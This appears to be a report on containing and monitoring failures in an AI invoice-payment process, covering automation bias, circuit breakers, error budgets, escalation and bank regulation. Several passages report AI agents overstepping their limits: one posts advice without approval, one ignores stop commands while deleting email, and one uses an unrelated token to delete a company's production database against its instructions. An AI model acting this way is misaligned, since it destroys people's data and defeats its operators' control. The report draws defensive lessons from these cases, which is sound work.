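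Showing the evidence beside the proposal makes checking faster. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations of its reasoning do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong answers. For the cleaning firm's invoice, the screen should show the invoiced rate next to the relevant line of the contract and the contract's dates. The language model's explanation of why the charge is valid can stay hidden until the clerk has looked at this evidence. The contract should come from the purchasing department's records, since the retriever may have picked last year's contract.

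It should also be as easy to reject a payment as to approve one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and corrected fewer mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. If approval takes one click and a hold requires a form with six fields, a busy clerk will approve too many payments. A company can log whether clerks open the contract. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used a similar measure of effort for an AI reviewer of financial figures, counting how often it looked up a source.

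Warnings can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six fictitious patients with advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also received a note on the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, which came from three other models. Their diagnostic scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's, though the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. A green rating could do harm when the rating models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, as language models often do.

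The company could instead hide the AI's answer when the AI's confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from giving clinicians wrong advice but led them to miss more conditions. The wording of prompts to reviewers also affects how many errors they accept. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who had to question an AI's assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who had to consider "what if" questions accepted the most.

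Clerks may also take warnings more seriously if they helped to design them. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that auditors were less likely to follow up red flags from data tests that they had not helped develop. Auditing is the closest to accounts payable of all the work covered by this evidence. Participants in the hiring and lending experiment complained that nobody told them when to override the AI or whether their decisions had turned out well. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the full report on that experiment, recommends giving reviewers guidelines for overriding the AI and access to data on their own performance.

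### Fewer cases for each reviewer

Capping the number of cases one person reviews in a day might help, given the drop in blocked commands after 50 requests. Ten clerks who share 1,343 invoices review about 134 each and pass 50 after two and a half hours. But invoice reviews take minutes rather than seconds, and no study here tests a cap on clerks. To find out whether a cap would help, the company can compare the share of planted errors that clerks catch early and late in a shift.

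Twelve reviewers would be busy 80% of the time and could handle the drift to 8% without a growing backlog. A three-minute review costs €3, or €60 an hour, so the two extra people cost €840 a day. If each error costs the company €400, they pay for themselves by catching about two more errors a day, which means raising the catch rate by just over half a percentage point. If the average error costs €20, they would have to catch 42 more a day, and the company would do better to review fewer invoices.

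Rotation moves clerks between review and other work before their attention fades. The findings on mind wandering make it plausible that this helps, but they don't show how long a shift should be or whether a change of task restores attention. Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed to solve the problem of people missing rare targets, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which areas they had not yet searched. Evidence is mixed on whether having two people search the same image helps.

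The company would save the most reviewer time by not requiring a person to approve every invoice, which would take more than 70 reviewers at three minutes an invoice. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and companies moved to sampling traffic. The invoice company can send flagged cases to clerks and use its random audit of 200 invoices to estimate how many errors get past both the detector and the clerks.

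The audit can't replace review before payment, since 200 invoices contain only about ten of the day's 490 errors. Auditors should also grade the AI's original proposal separately from the final outcome. Otherwise, clerks who work harder during a drift could keep the final error rate steady for a while and hide the fault until the backlog overwhelms them.

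## How is a failing process contained and restored?

Suppose the invoice company has monitors but no automatic controls, and Tuesday night's rebuild leaves it with the outdated contract index. From midnight, the process makes 1,000 more errors a day than usual, or about 42 an hour. By noon on Wednesday, several alarms have gone off, and the process has handled about 5,000 invoices with roughly 500 extra errors.

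### From the alarm to the review

The analyst on duty has to confirm that the alarm is real, and the quickest way is to rerun the known-answer cases. If the retriever found the right contract for an old invoice on Monday and finds an expired one today, something has changed. Checking 20 random invoices would be a poor test, because she would expect about three wrong ones with the fault and one without it, which is too small a difference to rely on. She should limit the check to fifteen minutes, during which about ten more errors will occur, and treat the alarm as real if she has no explanation by then.

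Next she grades the severity, which determines who responds and how quickly. Nobody knows the cause yet, so the grade should depend on the harm and on whether the company can undo it. Payments to unknown bank accounts would get the highest grade. Overpayments to regular suppliers, who can credit the difference, would rank lower, and needless holds would rank lowest. The first grade can be wrong. For example, Meta first graded a flaw in its Muse agent as SEV-2 and later lowered it to the less serious SEV-3, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. A team in doubt should start with the higher grade, because a grade that is too low lets the errors continue, which is worse than wasting a few people's afternoon.

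The analyst contains the failure before diagnosing it. She can hold every proposed payment that relied on Tuesday's index without knowing why the contracts are wrong. If the traces don't identify those payments, she stops the payment agent, which delays new invoices.

Engineers can then look for the faulty boundary by replaying one bad invoice with the payment agent disconnected, so the company doesn't pay it again. They give the language model the right contract. If it now decides correctly, the fault lies earlier in the process. They repeat the search on last week's index, and if that finds the right contract, the rebuild caused the fault.

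The quickest repair is usually to roll back to the last version that worked. The company must have kept that version, and some components must be rolled back together. If engineers restored an old index but left the query software on a newer embedding model, they would recreate the mismatch that lasted nine days in one of the incidents Paul and Nandy collected. Rolling back a rented language model may be impossible if the supplier has replaced it under the same name.

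Rolling back the index does not correct the 500 wrong decisions. Clerks would need 250 hours to recheck all 5,000 invoices. The team can narrow the search much faster by running the invoices through the restored process, still without paying anything, and comparing the new decisions with the old ones. If 100 decisions change by chance in addition to the 500 wrong ones, clerks have 600 invoices to check, which takes 30 hours. The team has time for only 57 extra reviews a day, so this would take more than ten working days without overtime. Clerks should start with the largest payments. The comparison can't find errors that the process makes with both indexes.

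Finally, the team reviews what happened and agrees on changes. For this fault, it could add a rule that compares contract dates with invoice dates, and turn some of the affected invoices into new known-answer cases. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) requires a review after any large incident, with at least one top-priority action to address the root cause.

### Who may stop the process

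If the analyst pauses payments for an hour, she delays about 417 of them, and most invoices aren't due for days or weeks. If she leaves the outdated index in use for that hour, the 42 extra errors cost about €840 at €20 each. Whoever is on duty should therefore be able to pause payments without anyone else's approval. Restarting is riskier because a mistake brings the fault back. The table shows one way to divide the authority to pause and restart payments, where the process owner is the manager responsible for accounts payable.

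| Action | Who may order it | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit another 200 invoices | Analyst on duty | Analyst on duty |
| Hold payments that relied on one index, model version or supplier | Analyst on duty | Process owner |
| Stop the payment agent | Analyst on duty, or an automatic control | Process owner, after the known-answer cases pass |
| Roll back a component | Engineer on duty | Engineer and process owner together |
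| Keep running above the agreed error limit | Process owner and finance director | Either of them |

The company has to settle this in advance because several departments can claim a say. IT runs the retriever, purchasing owns the contracts and finance controls the bank account. James Cook of IBM, quoted in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), says it becomes much harder to tell who is in charge of an agent's actions when the agent does work from several disciplines. A policy should also name someone to settle disputes. Thurgood's policy names the chief technology officer.

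The stop control must work even if the agent ignores commands to stop. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. It began deleting messages in bulk and ignored her commands to stop until she ended its processes on her device, according to The Tech Portal's *Rogue Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data to engineers* (2026). In the invoice process, the analyst's stop button should withdraw the payment agent's access to the bank. Somebody then has to compare the agent's records with the bank's, because the stop may have interrupted a payment.

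### Circuit breakers and other controls

A circuit breaker can cut off a failing component automatically, before an analyst has read the alarm. Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) describes three states. While the breaker is closed, calls reach the component and the breaker counts failures. When the count reaches a set limit, the breaker opens, and callers immediately get an error instead of waiting for a component that isn't working. After a set time, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a call through to test whether the component has recovered. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker*, a set number of consecutive successes closes the breaker, and a single failure opens it again. Staff still have to repair the component, and Fowler recommends that they also be able to open or reset the breaker by hand.

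An ordinary breaker counts timeouts and error messages, but the outdated index causes neither. Paul and Nandy therefore argue that a breaker for AI components must also track the quality of their output, such as the relevance of retrieved documents.

The limit must also suit the traffic. Paul and Nandy's breaker opens after five failures in 30 seconds, but the invoice process receives only three or four invoices in that time. Their breaker would open only if nearly every invoice failed during a busy half-minute. The company could instead count failures of the contract-date rule in batches of 50 invoices, which take about seven minutes to arrive, and open the breaker when a batch has five or more. If 1% of invoices normally fail that rule, the breaker opens by mistake about once a month. If the outdated index raises the share to 11%, the breaker opens after an average of 11 minutes and about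 76 invoices. The open breaker also stops invoices whose contract record has no dates, which the date rule alone would not hold.

In the trial state, ten invoices in a row would pass the date rule 31% of the time (0.89^10) even with the fault still present. The company would have to require 26 consecutive passes to bring that chance below 5%. The company should run the trial on cases with known answers, because a failed trial with real invoices could send money to the wrong place.

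A quality gate checks one component's output before the next component uses it. Paul and Nandy placed a gate after the retriever and required an average similarity above 0.62. This gate would have caught the nine-day mismatch immediately, since the average had fallen to 0.41. Their semantic validators check whether an output makes sense, for instance whether an hourly rate is plausible for a cleaning firm.

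Isolation gives each component its own memory, connections and quota of calls to outside services. arc42's *Circuit Breaker* uses the shipbuilding term "bulkhead" for this. If the language model's provider slows down, requests waiting on it can't use up the connections that the fraud scorer needs.

Typed interfaces define the exact form of everything that crosses a boundary, and the software rejects anything else. If the only valid decisions are "pay", "hold" and "query", the answer "on hold" causes a visible error instead of a payment. If amounts must arrive as a whole number of cents, the software rejects the text "1.250". But if the document reader has already wrongly converted €1,250 into 125 cents, the interface accepts the amount because it is a whole number.

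### Testing the controls with deliberate faults

Paul and Nandy tested these controls by fault injection, or causing faults on purpose. Their test system had six components: a router for incoming queries, a retriever, a reranker that re-sorts the retrieved documents, a language model, a component that calls four outside tools, and an orchestrator. They designed 23 faults, one for each failure mode they had found in their incident reports. One fault silently swapped the embedding model, and another slowed responses. They ran 100 trials of each fault with and without each control.

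| Control | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | A fault reached 0.4 components on average instead of 3.8 | Under 2 milliseconds, and 30 seconds of substitute answers after opening |
| Quality gates | Caught 73% of silent failures | Median of 120 milliseconds per request |
| Semantic validators | Caught 81% of outputs with the right structure but the wrong meaning | 80–150 milliseconds |
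| Isolation | A fault affected 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78% | 18% more memory at peak |
| Typed interfaces | Prevented 92% of component integration failures | 5–15 milliseconds per boundary |

At these rates, the five controls together would add about a third of a second to an invoice that crosses four boundaries. Where speed matters, Paul and Nandy suggest running the quality gates in the background, where they can raise an alarm but can't block a result. A payment can wait a third of a second, so the invoice company should let its gates block results.

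Systems with three or more of the controls recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems that had only unstructured monitoring. The invoice process handles about 140 invoices in the 20 minutes saved, but about 42,000 in the average time it takes to detect a silent failure. The company therefore has much more to gain from controls that reveal faults early than from faster recovery.

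The measured effects are probably too favourable. The comparison systems did not even retry with growing pauses, which is standard practice, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that this baseline is naive. They used one test system, with no trial in live production, and its language models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) were small ones from 2024. They also designed both the faults and the controls, and repeating a known fault 100 times does not show how the controls would handle faults that nobody anticipated.

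It is also unclear whether the recovery times come from the fault-injection trials. In their paper, Paul and Nandy write that no single control addresses more than 40% of failure modes. In their conference slides, 40% is the largest reduction in recovery time from a single control, based on a comparison of matched groups of incidents. The experiment gives a company good reason to try these controls on its own process, but not to expect the same percentages.

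### Error budgets

Some faults are too small to justify stopping all payments but too expensive to leave alone for months. Google's engineers handle these with an error budget, the number of failures a service may have in a set period. In Thurgood's example, a service must succeed on 99.9% of requests, so it may fail on 1,000 of the million requests it receives in four weeks. If it exceeds this budget, the team halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its objective again. The policy targets changes because they cause roughly 70% of Google's outages.

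Suppose the invoice company accepts at most 5.5% wrong invoices over 30 days, counting the AI's decisions before clerks correct them. The budget is

0.055 × 300,000 = 16,500

The baseline of 490 errors a day uses 14,700 of these and leaves a margin of 1,800. At an error rate of 8%, the 310 extra errors a day use up the margin in about six days. The outdated index would use it up in less than two days.

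Google's rules would need adjustment to work for the invoice process. Normal background errors use half of the budget in an example from Google Cloud, but 89% in the invoice process, which leaves a margin of 1,800 errors. Thurgood requires a review when one incident uses more than 20% of the budget. For the invoice company that would be 3,300 errors, so an incident could use up the whole margin without triggering a review. Google Cloud (2018) advises waiting to resume changes until about 20% of the budget is free again. The invoice process normally has only 11% free, so the company would probably never resume changes. It can fix both rules by applying the percentages to the margin instead of the whole budget. It would then review any incident that causes more than 360 extra errors, a total reached in just over a day at an error rate of 8%.

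The company can only estimate how much of the budget it has used. Its 200 daily audits give 6,000 results in 30 days, enough to measure an error rate near 4.9% to within about 0.55 percentage points, or 1,600 invoices. That uncertainty is almost as large as the margin. The budget can therefore guide monthly decisions about changes, but the company needs its alarms and breakers to decide whether to stop payments today.

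Halting changes has drawbacks. After a week at 8%, the process would stay over budget for 25 days after the repair, until enough bad days dropped out of the 30-day window. Google Cloud acknowledges that a month-long freeze may be unacceptable and suggests drastically slowing the pace of changes instead. A freeze also can't prevent a supplier's model update or a new invoice layout. People have to agree to a freeze in advance. Google's *Implementing SLOs* lists a written commitment to use the budget for decisions as one of the conditions for adopting a budget.

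### When people can't take over

A fallback is the simpler or manual way of working that a company uses while a component is cut off. The invoice process can't fall back on manual work alone. Handling every invoice by hand would take 500 hours a day, and the ten reviewers have 70, enough for 14% of the invoices. The company would need another 62 people, and it can't hire and train them at short notice.

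In a partial fallback, the clerks handle the payments that could do the most damage. The numbers in this example are assumptions, and a company would use figures from its own records.

| Invoices | Number a day | Treatment during the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Small and routine, with a known supplier and account and an amount that matches the purchase order | 6,000 | Ordinary code pays them without the retriever or the language model |
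| Large or unusual, or due within a week | 1,000 | The process holds them until a clerk has checked them against the purchasing department's records |
| All others | 3,000 | They wait for the repair |

The clerks spend 50 hours a day on the 1,000 invoices and have 20 hours left to correct decisions the faulty process has already made. Waiting does little harm because suppliers usually allow several weeks for payment. Fowler gives a similar example of queuing a credit card authorisation for later.

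This fallback lasts about a week. After that, the waiting invoices come due at a rate of 3,000 a day, and clerks would need 150 hours to process each day's invoices. Once the process is working again, it can handle the accumulated 21,000 invoices itself, but the detector will flag about 2,800 of them, enough to occupy the whole team for two days. The company should also test the simple payment code on audited past invoices in advance. Without that test, it won't know whether the code makes fewer errors than the process it replaces, which has a 14.9% error rate.

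### Two hours of exposed data at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The Information reported from internal documents that the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours people at Meta could see company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta graded the incident SEV1, its second-highest level, and told reporters that "no user data was mishandled", according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

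Srikumar and Nguyen write that two hours passed before anyone caught the exposure. According to the news reports, the whole exposure, including the repair, lasted two hours, so detection probably took at most that long.

Meta's spokesperson said that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer who acted on its advice could have prevented the incident by doing other checks. The post was labeled as AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. But the agent had published the advice without anyone's approval. Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified causes, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*.

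If the agent had needed approval to post, someone might have spotted the mistake. After the employee acted, switching off the agent would not have helped, because the harm now came from the access permissions. A control on permissions would have worked whether the bad advice came from an AI or a person. For example, Meta could require a second person to approve any change that widens access to user data, or make such changes expire after 15 minutes unless someone confirms them. The expiry rule could have cut the exposure from two hours to 15 minutes.

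### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credentials problem, which it tried to solve by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions at Railway, the company that hosted the data. In nine seconds, a single call erased the database and the backups stored with it. The agent's standing instructions prohibited destructive actions that the user had not requested.

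Crane noticed the failure almost immediately. He told Aquino that he was watching from his computer and started getting texts because systems were going down. He alerted Railway within ten minutes, but by then there was nothing left to contain. A circuit breaker that waits for five failures could not have helped, because a single call did all the damage.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, although it had separate off-site backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the data was back on Sunday,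 within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive getting involved. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Most of the two days therefore seems to have been spent trying to reach someone who could use the backups.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface and to backups. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. A token that worked only in the test environment would have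 prevented the deletion.

The invoice company can apply both remedies. It can ask the bank to accept payments from the agent only up to a set amount and only to accounts on an approved list. It can also hold approved payments for 24 hours before sending them. At noon on Wednesday, every payment the process had approved since midnight would still be waiting, so the analyst could cancel the wrong ones before any money left the bank.

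The missing delay had already affected a Railway customer on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. In a support thread, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), the customer explains that they had two conflicting volumes, used the same call and deleted the one with the live data. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made on the website. Railway added the delay after PocketOS lost its data.

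## When must a warning go to management, suppliers or regulators?

Railway's support employee could explain the missing deletion delay to a customer, but changing how deletions work takes much more authority. In the invoice process, the analyst on duty can pause payments, but she can't accept higher losses, renegotiate a contract or notify a regulator on the company's behalf.

The team must escalate a warning when losses exceed what the team is allowed to accept, when the remedy needs authority the team doesn't have, or when a contract or law sets a deadline for telling someone outside the company. For each case, the company should decide in advance who receives the warning and what that person must do with it.

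### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router built up positions in 45 minutes that eventually cost the firm more than $460 million. The main public account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid $12 million, in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013).

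The router was ordinary software, but it failed at a boundary between components, as combined AI processes often do. It received customers' orders from other components, split them into smaller orders and sent these to the exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server kept sending smaller orders even after the customers' orders were complete. Another part of the system had recorded that they were complete but didn't pass this on to the router.

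The first warnings came before trading opened at 9:30. From 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails, each naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to find the fault afterwards.

After the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight's unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. At an even rate of growth in that account, they would have passed the limit in about one second. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, raised no automatic alarm and couldn't stop orders. Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading, and one attempted repair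 removed the new code from the seven servers that had it installed correctly, which activated Power Peg there too.

The emails reached staff, but no particular person had to respond. If one named employee had been required to investigate within 30 minutes, Knight would still have had about an hour before trading opened. This is easier to see in hindsight, since "disabled" may have looked harmless and the SEC order does not state how many other automated emails staff received. That is a good reason to decide in advance which messages count as alarms. The $2 million limit had a different defect, because nothing happened when the account exceeded it.

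### How much loss the company accepts

Operational risk managers start from the risk appetite, which is the amount of loss a company's board is willing to accept in order to do business. In the invoice process, 216 wrong invoices a day remain after review. At €20 each, they cost about €1.6 million a year. If the board accepts up to €2.2 million a year, about 300 wrong invoices a day can remain after review, or 3% of the total.

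An average can't protect the company against a single €400,000 payment to a fraudster, so the board should add a separate rule, for example that the company never pays into a bank account nobody has confirmed.

A loss record shows whether the company stays within its risk appetite. Each entry gives the date of the error, the date of its discovery, the cost, the amount recovered and the component or boundary at fault. The company should also record near misses, which are failures caught before they cost money. Clerks stop about 274 wrong invoices a day, too many to describe individually, so the company could write up only those that involve a bank account or more than €10,000 and count the rest.

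Near misses matter most for large losses, which are too rare to estimate from the loss record alone. If the company has gone three years without a large fraud, the true rate could still be as high as one a year, at 95% confidence. If clerks stopped 19 forged account changes last year and catch 95% of planted forgeries in tests, one more forgery probably got through, and the company should look for it.

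Records help only if someone checks what else could fail in the same way. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight limited the hours of the system involved, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. The SEC found that the firm had not considered whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Ten months later, one of those systems caused a loss about 60 times as large. The invoice company could make the same mistake if it responded to the outdated index only by adding a date check for contracts. It should also check whether its purchase orders and supplier accounts could be out of date.

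### Four indicators for the invoice process

A key risk indicator usually has two limits, amber and red. At amber, the owner has to explain the change or correct it early. At red, the company has reached its risk appetite, and someone must restrict the process or formally accept the risk. The alarms described earlier go to an analyst within minutes or days, while managers use key risk indicators to check whether the alarms and repairs are keeping losses acceptable.

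The table gives four indicators for the invoice company. The limits for the first three follow from the numbers in the example, and the limits for the known-answer cases are assumptions.

| Indicator and normal level | Owner | Amber: limit, action and deadline | Red: limit, action and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoices after review, from 30 days of audits (2.2%) | Process owner | 2.5%: explain the rise to the finance director within three working days | 3%: limit or pause the process within one working day, unless the finance director agrees in writing to continue |
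| Payments to unconfirmed bank accounts (none) | Head of treasury | One stopped at the last check: find out within a day how it got that far | One sent: stop the payment agent and ask the bank to recall the money within an hour |
| Flagged invoices still waiting at the end of the day (few) | Head of the review team | 150: bring in trained staff the next working day | 450: tell the process owner the same day, who must add reviewers or reduce the number of new invoices within a day |
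| Known-answer cases that give a new result without a recorded change (up to 2 in 100) | Manager of AI suppliers | 5: ask the suppliers for an explanation within one working day and double the audit | 10: return to the previous version or hold the affected payments within four hours |

The first indicator covers the whole chain. In 30 days, auditors check 6,000 invoices and normally find about 130 that are still wrong after review. The amber limit corresponds to 150 wrong invoices, which happens by chance about 4% of the time. The red limit corresponds to 180, which almost never happens by chance. If the AI's error rate rises to 8% and the clerks keep up, the share of wrong invoices after review rises to about 3.5%. The 30-day average then reaches amber in about eight days and red in about 19. With the outdated index, it reaches amber on the second day and red on the third, but the daily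 alarms have to stop the payments long before that.

Without this indicator, a general decline could go unnoticed. Suppose each of the five components has its own manager, who must report an error rate above 1.5%. If all five rates rise from 1% to 1.4%, none of the managers has anything to report. But the chance of at least one error on an invoice is now

1 − 0.986^5 ≈ 6.8%

The process makes about 680 errors a day instead of 490. About 300 remain after review, which is the red limit for the whole chain.

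Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation* describes the same problem in banks. The vendor was commenting on draft practices from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Certavixx argues that the departments for model risk, cyber risk, data and suppliers each see one component, while nobody is responsible for the authority of the whole system. The invoice company's process owner therefore needs authority over all five components, including those that belong to IT and purchasing.

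The backlog gives an earlier warning than the error rate. At an AI error rate of 8%, the backlog grows by 160 invoices a day, reaching amber on the first day and red on the third. When one reviewer is absent, it grows by 83 invoices a day and reaches amber on the second day.

Managers often combine indicators into a single score, which can hide the one that matters. A payment to an unconfirmed account is still a serious problem when three other indicators are green. Certavixx Technologies proposes a short list of failures that strengths elsewhere can never offset, such as unrestricted access to customers' money or an emergency stop that nobody has tested.

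### Who checks the owners

Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The first line is the people who run the process, here the clerks, the engineers and the process owner. They own the risk and respond to warnings. The second line is the risk function, which helps set the limits and challenges the first line's figures. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board on whether the other two are doing their jobs. Internal audit is separate from the daily audit sample of 200 invoices, despite the similar name.

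US bank regulators call a good second-line review "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says this requires relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. A junior analyst who understands the retriever but can't get a meeting with the process owner lacks that standing. According to the same guidance, internal audit should generally judge whether the company's practices are rigorous and whether people follow them, rather than repeat the model testing.

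In the invoice company, the risk function should draw the audit sample and calculate the first indicator, because the process owner has an interest in a low figure. Internal audit can take the last ten red warnings and check who received each one, when that person acted and whether they took the required action. A company too small for three departments can give the second-line work to someone who doesn't report to the process owner, and ask an outside accountant to review it once a year.

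### Terms to agree with AI suppliers

When test cases with known answers suddenly give new results, the company needs to know what its AI suppliers have changed, but the suppliers may have no duty to tell it. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* cites an analysis by the law firm Polsinelli, which says a supplier can switch the underlying model or add an agent under a contract written before either change. The firm recommends contracts that oblige the supplier to announce important changes, report incidents and help investigate them. They should also let the customer audit the supplier and settle who pays for mistakes.

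Notice of a model change must allow time for testing. Checking 1,000 invoices with the new version takes 83 hours, or about six working days for two people, and engineers may then have to adjust the control logic. Thirty days' notice would be enough if the old version stays available throughout. The clause should also cover changes to the output format, since returning "on hold" instead of "hold" can do as much damage as a worse model.

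The supplier's logs should identify the version that handled each invoice and include the company's invoice identifier. The company should be able to obtain these logs for at least six months, because disputes can take months to arrive.

The deadline for a supplier to report an incident should be set in hours. If a supplier's fault raises the AI's error rate to 8% and the clerks keep up, about 136 more wrong invoices than usual get past review each day. At €20 each, the losses reach about €2,700 if the supplier reports the fault after 24 hours and about €8,200 if it reports after 72 hours. The company should also have a duty to send the supplier the traces that point to a fault in the supplier's component.

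The company also needs the right to suspend the service immediately without paying a penalty, even if it can't yet prove whose component is at fault. That right is of little use without a fallback, and the partial fallback for the invoice process lasts only about a week, so the contract should also require the supplier to help move the work elsewhere.

If a supplier runs the payment agent, the contract has to define what the agent may do. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) advises banks to write limits they can test, including the exact threshold at which an agent must stop and ask a person. For example, the contract might let the agent pay up to €5,000 into accounts on file and require it to ask about everything else. If the agent pays a correct €6,000 invoice without asking, the company loses nothing, but the supplier should still have to report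 the payment because the control failed. Mayer Brown suggests that the parties can limit compensation to serious breaches while requiring reports of every action outside the agent's authority.

These recommendations come from law firms that advise on such contracts, but a small customer of a large model provider will usually have to accept standard terms. It can still choose a dated model version where the provider offers one, run test cases with known answers every day and keep its own log of what crosses each boundary. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, banks should likewise monitor the results of bought-in models, even if vendors withhold their code, data or methods.

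### What bank regulators in the US and Singapore expect

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve, issued guidance known as SR 26-2 to replace their guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it advises banks to assess the risk of their models both individually and in aggregate. Aggregate risk includes interactions and dependencies among models, which can cause cascades, as well as shared assumptions, data or methods that could harm several models at once through common-cause failures.

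However, SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank ran the invoice process, the guidance would probably cover the fraud scorer but not the language model or the payment agent, so its advice on how models interact would leave out two of the five components. A footnote adds that the bank's general risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover.

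The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The regulators said in April that they would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). They do not appear to have issued this request by early December. One of them, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, published a separate request in late November that mentions agentic AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes it as a consultation on how the agency examines banks' information technology.

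The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what US law previously called artificial intelligence. It ties the strength of controls to the consequences of a failure. According to the framework, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists payment agents among the uses that may receive closer attention.

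The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that the framework creates no new requirements and that banks don't need a separate risk appetite for AI. A bank could therefore put wrong AI payments under the same loss limit as wrong manual payments. Examiners can still ask difficult questions without a binding rule. In October, a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), said US regulators were asking banks how they limit and audit AI agents and how they can shut them down.

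The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has gone further. Its guidelines of 7 October 2026 apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert. Unlike MAS's SAFR checkpoint design, they set out supervisory expectations. The guidelines take effect in two phases:

- From 7 October 2027, institutions should have oversight by the board, an inventory of their AI systems and a way to assess the risks.
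- By 7 October 2028, they should also have the controls for testing, monitoring and human oversight, along with the staff and technology these need.

The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that the board and senior management must set a clear risk appetite. If an institution can't bring the risks of a supplier's AI within that appetite, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* adds that management must establish clear internal reporting of AI incidents. The inventory must name the people accountable for each system. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

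### What the EU AI Act requires

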